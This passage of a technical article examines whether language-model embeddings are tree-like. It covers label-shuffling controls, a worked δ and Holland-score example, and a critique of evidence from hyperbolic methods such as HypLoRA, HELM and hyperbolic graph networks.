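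Linguists have used this approach to check trees of the Austronesian languages. *How Accurate and Robust Are the Phylogenetic Estimates of Austronesian Language Relationships?* compares 4,200 inferred trees with an established classification. It scores the disagreement between two trees from 0 to 1 by counting the sets of four languages they arrange differently, and includes 1,000 random trees for comparison. The random trees are needed to show the score expected by chance, which is about two thirds, rather than 1, when both trees resolve every set of four.

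The usual way to get the chance level for language models is to shuffle the labels. This changes only which word goes with which vector, so every distance and every value of δ stays the same. If the quartet agreement is much higher for the true labels than for the shuffled ones, dimension, vector lengths and outliers can't be the whole explanation. Word frequency can still explain the difference, because if a taxonomy groups common words with common words, the branch between short and long vectors will match it. Shuffling labels only among words of similar frequency removes this explanation.

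*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses shuffled labels to test for hierarchy in concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges word senses from general to specific. The study samples trees of 15 concepts, in which every concept above the lowest level has two children, and compares the main directions in the dot products between the model's vectors with those of a perfect tree. One baseline shuffles the vectors across all concepts, and another shuffles them only within each tree. The study also reports the overlap with a random subspace, which is k/15 for k directions.

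Shuffling labels within each tree is the stricter control because it keeps the same 15 vectors, which rules out a shared topic as the explanation. It doesn't rule out word frequency, because general words such as "animal" are often more common than specific ones, and shuffling across levels breaks that pattern too. The study's title attributes the hierarchy to the words that appear together in text. No shuffle of labels could rule out that explanation, because it concerns where a hierarchy comes from.

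In *Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope*, Naddeo, Linkerhägner and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict the path lengths between the 781 nodes of a tree. In three dimensions, hyperbolic networks had much lower errors than Euclidean ones. When Naddeo and colleagues shuffled the path lengths among the pairs of nodes, all the networks had about the same error, 0.15 to 0.16, although the input was still a perfect tree with δ = 0.

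### Repeated samples

Any of these results can depend on which tokens were sampled, so each needs an uncertainty interval. A bootstrap is a poor way to get one because it draws tokens with replacement, which creates duplicates. With 50 draws from 50 tokens, about 12% of quadruples contain a repeat, and δ and h are both 0 for those quadruples. Gray and colleagues tried several bootstrap schemes for the Holland score and found none powerful and robust enough. Murawaki says that no known test can compare two such scores.

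Drawing fresh tokens without replacement is safer than drawing with replacement. Whole categories should enter or leave the sample together, because ten names of fish aren't ten independent pieces of evidence about where fish belong. Similarly, the WordNet study draws up to 5,000 small trees under each root, and these aren't independent if they share concepts. Repeated sampling reduces the effect of chance in the choice of tokens, but it doesn't correct errors that affect every sample equally, such as a missing factor of 2 or an outlier in every text.

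### From distances to a verdict

This example uses eight words in four pairs: cat and dog, trout and salmon, apple and pear, carrot and onion. The taxonomy groups mammals with fish as animals, and fruit with vegetables as plants. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that both words in a pair are equally far from any word outside it. The table gives the distances between pairs, with the distance within each pair on the diagonal.

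| | Mammals | Fish | Fruit | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Fish | | 8.0 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Fruit | | | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| Vegetables | | | | 8.0 |

There are 70 quadruples, and 54 of them contain at least one complete pair. For cat, dog, trout and apple, the sums are 18.3, 20.1 and 20.1, so both δ and h are 0. The same happens in the other 53. The remaining 16 quadruples contain one word from each pair, and all of them have the same sums:

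- mammals with fish, fruit with vegetables: 10.0 + 10.2 = 20.2
- mammals with fruit, fish with vegetables: 10.1 + 9.9 = 20.0
- mammals with vegetables, fish with fruit: 10.3 + 10.3 = 20.6

These give δ = 0.2 and h = 0.67. Over the whole set, the maximum δ_rel is 0.04 and the mean is 0.009, which is also the mean for Gaussian points in 4,096 dimensions. δ_rel therefore gives no sign of structure.

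The average Holland score is 0.15. Eight Gaussian points would score 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so these words are clearly not arranged at random. But four pairs at equal distances, with a little noise, would score about 0.11, so the pairs alone are enough to explain the low score.

The taxonomy predicts the smallest sum correctly in 54 of the 70 quadruples, or 77%. Of the 315 ways to assign the eight words to places in the taxonomy, only three get 54 or more right, so a random assignment would do this well about 1% of the time. On this result alone, a paper could report that the embeddings contain the taxonomy.

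All 54 correct predictions come from quadruples with a complete pair. Keeping each pair together and shuffling only which pairs share a kingdom tests the upper level. This gives three possible arrangements. The true arrangement and the one that groups mammals with vegetables each predict 54 quadruples correctly, while the one that groups mammals with fruit predicts all 70 correctly.

The model places the words of each pair close together, but there is no evidence for a level above the pairs. Eight words are too few to provide it, because four pairs can be split into two kingdoms of two in only three ways, so even a correct upper level would come out best by chance one time in three. Eight pairs can be split into two kingdoms of four in 35 ways, which would reduce the probability of a perfect match by chance to about 3%.

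## Do gains from hyperbolic models confirm the measurement?

Some researchers also use indirect evidence to support reading δ as a sign that embeddings are tree-like. Hyperbolic space fits trees better than Euclidean space does, so if embeddings are tree-like, hyperbolic methods should work better than Euclidean ones. Several papers report that they do. This evidence doesn't depend on base points, diameters or a factor of 2.

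The claim about trees is correct. In a star with three arms of length 1, any two tips are 2 apart along the arms. In flat space of any number of dimensions, three points at distance 1 from a centre can't all be more than √3 (about 1.73) apart. In the hyperbolic plane, scaling up the star lets us get its distances as close to the right proportions as we like. Rik Sarkar proved in 2011 that the same is true of every tree. But a gain in accuracy is evidence for a tree only if the gain would be less likely without one.

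### HypLoRA against Euclidean fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues used HypLoRA, their hyperbolic method, and its Euclidean counterparts, LoRA and DoRA, to fine-tune six models on arithmetic problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model | LoRA | DoRA | HypLoRA | Gain over LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.7 | 43.9 | 44.4 | +0.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.0 | – | 51.5 | +0.5 |
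| Gemma-7B | 68.6 | 71.0 | 71.2 | +2.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 71.9 | 72.4 | 74.2 | +2.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.7 | 72.5 | 77.8 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8 | 82.5 | 88.3 | +7.5 |

HypLoRA also beats LoRA on commonsense questions, by 1.8 to 4.0 points on average for the three models tested.

The gains for the two oldest models could be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. For LLaMA-7B, Yang and colleagues also list a LoRA score of 44.6 from an earlier paper, and this is higher than HypLoRA's score. On MAWPS, the easiest of the four collections, HypLoRA scores lower than LoRA with five of the six models. But the gain for Qwen2.5-7B is far too large to be explained by the choice of test problems.

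Tuning may explain part of the gains. Yang and colleagues used one learning rate for every method but tried two starting curvatures for HypLoRA. For Gemma3-4B, the two curvatures gave 77.8% and 75.8%, so about half of the gain over LoRA depends on which one is used. They report a single number for each setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

### The hyperbolic step only changes lengths

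LoRA multiplies a layer's input x by two small trainable matrices, A and B, and adds the result, BAx, to the layer's output. HypLoRA maps x into hyperbolic space, multiplies by BA there, and maps the result back. Yang and colleagues' Proposition 1 attributes to this procedure extra terms that depend on ‖x‖, the length of x. With curvature −1/K, their approximation of the update is

$$\left(1+\frac{\|x\|^2}{6K}\right)BAx .$$

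They argue that more specific tokens have longer vectors, so the extra term helps the model represent a hierarchy.

The maps in their appendix also give an exact formula:

$$\sqrt K\;\operatorname{arsinh}\!\left(\frac{\|BAx\|}{\|x\|}\,\sinh\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt K}\right)\frac{BAx}{\|BAx\|}.$$

For the same A and B, this update has the same direction as LoRA's and differs only in length. The table shows the effect for K = 0.5 when BA shrinks the input to a tenth of its length.

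| Length of x | Length of LoRA update | Length of HypLoRA update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 0.57 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 8.37 |

The first two lengths are averages for LLaMA3-8B's token embeddings, first for function words and then for specific words. The third is the average for specific words in Gemma-7B.

The formula uses the lengths of x and BAx but not the distances between tokens, so HypLoRA would stretch each vector in the same way whether the tokens formed a tree, a grid or a random cloud. Treating short and long vectors differently could help a model distinguish frequent tokens from rare ones even if the tokens don't form a tree.

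HypLoRA's advantage may not come from differences in length between token vectors. Its adapters sit inside the layers, and most current models rescale hidden states to a common length before each block. Learned weights for each coordinate restore some of the variation, but the inputs to the attention matrices probably differ much less in length than token embeddings do. The hyperbolic step would then mostly enlarge small updates, and a higher learning rate or scale factor might have the same effect in ordinary LoRA.

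Yang and colleagues also compare individual solutions. In one problem, LoRA adds five test scores and gets 380, while HypLoRA gets the correct 400. They suggest that hyperbolic space keeps similar numbers further apart, but they don't measure the distance between the two numbers in either model.

### Gains don't follow δ

If tree-like embeddings caused the gains, models with a lower δ should benefit more. Yang and colleagues report δ_rel for the token embeddings of four of the six models. Of these four, Gemma-7B has the highest average δ_rel (0.11) and the largest gain, while LLaMA3-8B has the lowest (0.07) and the second largest gain. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the two models with the largest gains overall have no published values for token embeddings.

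The comparison between data sets goes against the argument. The table averages over the same four models.

| Data set | δ_rel of token embeddings | Gain over LoRA, points |
|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 0.08 | −1.6 |
| SVAMP | 0.09 | +1.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.09 | +1.9 |
| AQuA | 0.10 | +3.2 |

HypLoRA loses accuracy on the data set with the most tree-like embeddings and gains most on the one with the least tree-like embeddings. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger gains on hard problems to the hierarchical structure of multi-step reasoning. They may be right, but a low δ for the token embeddings doesn't predict this pattern. The pattern is also uncertain, because MAWPS and AQuA have only about 250 test problems each, so a difference of three percentage points is seven or eight problems.

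The δ of the fine-tuned models isn't closely related to their accuracy either. For Gemma3-4B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, HypLoRA scores 6.0 points higher than LoRA, while δ_rel in the last layer is almost the same (0.20 against 0.21). On WinoGrande, HypLoRA has a clearly lower δ_rel (0.12 against 0.16) but scores 0.2 points lower.

### HELM's scores are close to guessing

*HELM* trains hyperbolic language models from scratch on about 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and compares each with a Euclidean model of similar size trained on the same data. A dense hyperbolic model with 115 million parameters averages 24.0% on five multiple-choice tests, against 23.3% for a LLaMA-style Euclidean model. Hyperbolic mixture-of-experts models also score higher than their Euclidean counterparts, averaging 24.2% against 22.8% at 120 million parameters and 24.9% against 23.9% at 1 billion.

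Random guessing would average about 24.0%, because CommonsenseQA has five options per question and the other four tests almost always have four. All six averages are within 1.2 points of 24.0%, so there is little sign that any of the models can answer the questions.

The largest gain is 4 points, from 23.4% to 27.4% on OpenBookQA. The test has 500 questions, so the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points. On MMLU, a much larger test of general knowledge, the hyperbolic billion-parameter model scores 25.9% and the Euclidean one 23.6%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this gap, but it could arise if the models favor certain answer letters. A model that always picks the same letter scores above or below 25%, depending on how often that letter is correct.

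The hyperbolic models also take longer to train. The larger one took about 72 hours and its Euclidean counterpart about 40 on the same machine, so the Euclidean model could have trained on 1.8 times as much text in the same time. Comparing how well the models predict unseen text would be a more sensitive test at this size than multiple-choice questions. But even a clear advantage for *HELM* wouldn't show that existing Euclidean models have tree-like embeddings, because *HELM* learns its own embeddings during training.

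### Tests on graphs with a known δ

Graph neural networks allow a more direct test because the δ of the graph is known. Many papers justify using hyperbolic networks by the low δ of their graphs. *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (Katsman and Gilbert, 2024) found that a Euclidean network with no access to the graph could match or beat the hyperbolic ones on most of the benchmarks with the most tree-like graphs.

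Katsman and Gilbert tested a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which receives the features of each node but not the links between nodes. In the public code that several papers used, two lines forced the MLP's vectors into a ball of radius 1. After they removed those lines, the MLP predicted links much better. On Disease, a data set whose graph is a tree, the percentage of cases in which it ranked a real link above a false one rose from 72.6% to 98.7%. On a related data set, it rose from 55.3% to 99.1%. If a network can solve a task without the graph, success at that task doesn't show that the graph's geometry matters.

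Katsman and Gilbert also object to how these networks map node features into hyperbolic space. Yang and colleagues use the same map in their derivation for HypLoRA. It stretches each vector away from an arbitrary origin, and nothing guarantees that the features were already hierarchical. The map itself can create tree-like distances. If the corners of a square are each 5 from the origin, mapping them into hyperbolic space of curvature −1 lowers their δ_rel from 0.586 to 0.14.

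Naddeo and colleagues responded to this criticism with a new comparison that gave all networks the same tuning budget. The table shows the difference in points between the best hyperbolic network and the best Euclidean one.

| Data set | δ of the graph | Links, without the MLP | Links, with the MLP | Node classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0 | +4.7 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| Airport | 2 | +1.6 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
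| Cora | 4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| PubMed | 4.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| CiteSeer | 6.5 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.9 |

Among networks that use the graph, the gain in predicting links falls steadily as δ rises, as predicted. Including the MLP in the comparison removes the gain on Disease, which supports Katsman and Gilbert's criticism of the benchmark. But when Naddeo and colleagues added noise to the node features, the MLP fell behind and the hyperbolic networks kept an advantage on the two most tree-like graphs. Hyperbolic geometry can therefore help when the features alone aren't enough.

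Hyperbolic models show no comparable gain in predicting node classes, even on the same graphs. Naddeo and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. Their networks predict links from the distances between vectors, so a space that reproduces the graph's distances helps. Classification only requires the classes to be separate, and none of the networks trained for it produced vectors that reproduced the graph's distances well.

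A third task supports this explanation. The networks had to predict each node's distance from the root of a tree. The best hyperbolic network had an average error of 0.07 steps, against 0.21 for the best Euclidean one. When Naddeo and colleagues shuffled the targets, every network had an error of about 1.2.

The hyperbolic networks' advantage also depends on dimension, and it disappeared when Naddeo and colleagues repeated their path-length experiment in 128 dimensions. Language models have thousands of dimensions, and predicting the next token is a classification task. If these findings carry over, a language model could contain a taxonomy and still gain nothing from hyperbolic geometry. Neither a gain nor the lack of one would then be strong evidence about whether the model contains a hierarchy.

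### Controls for HypLoRA

The natural control is a Euclidean adapter whose updates depend on length in the same way. If it used the exact formula above, it would be HypLoRA under another name, so the control needs a different rule for the length of the update. Three versions would test different explanations:

- **LoRA with a tuned scale factor and learning rate** tests whether larger updates are enough.
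- **LoRA multiplied by 1 + a‖x‖², with a learned,** tests whether a simple dependence on length is enough.
- **The same construction on a sphere,** which replaces sinh with sine and arsinh with arcsine, tests whether the curvature has to be negative. It only works if K is large enough for the inputs to fit on the sphere.

If any of these matched HypLoRA over several training runs, HypLoRA's gains would not be evidence that the distances between tokens resemble those in a tree. Even if HypLoRA beat all three, this would show only that its way of changing lengths suits the task.

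Testing whether HypLoRA's gains come from tree-like structure requires datasets that differ only in their hierarchy. Researchers could train some small models on artificial text with nested categories and others on text with the same word frequencies but no nesting. They could then fine-tune each model separately with LoRA and HypLoRA on tasks of equal difficulty. If HypLoRA outperformed LoRA only in the models trained on nested categories, that would be evidence that it exploits the hierarchy.
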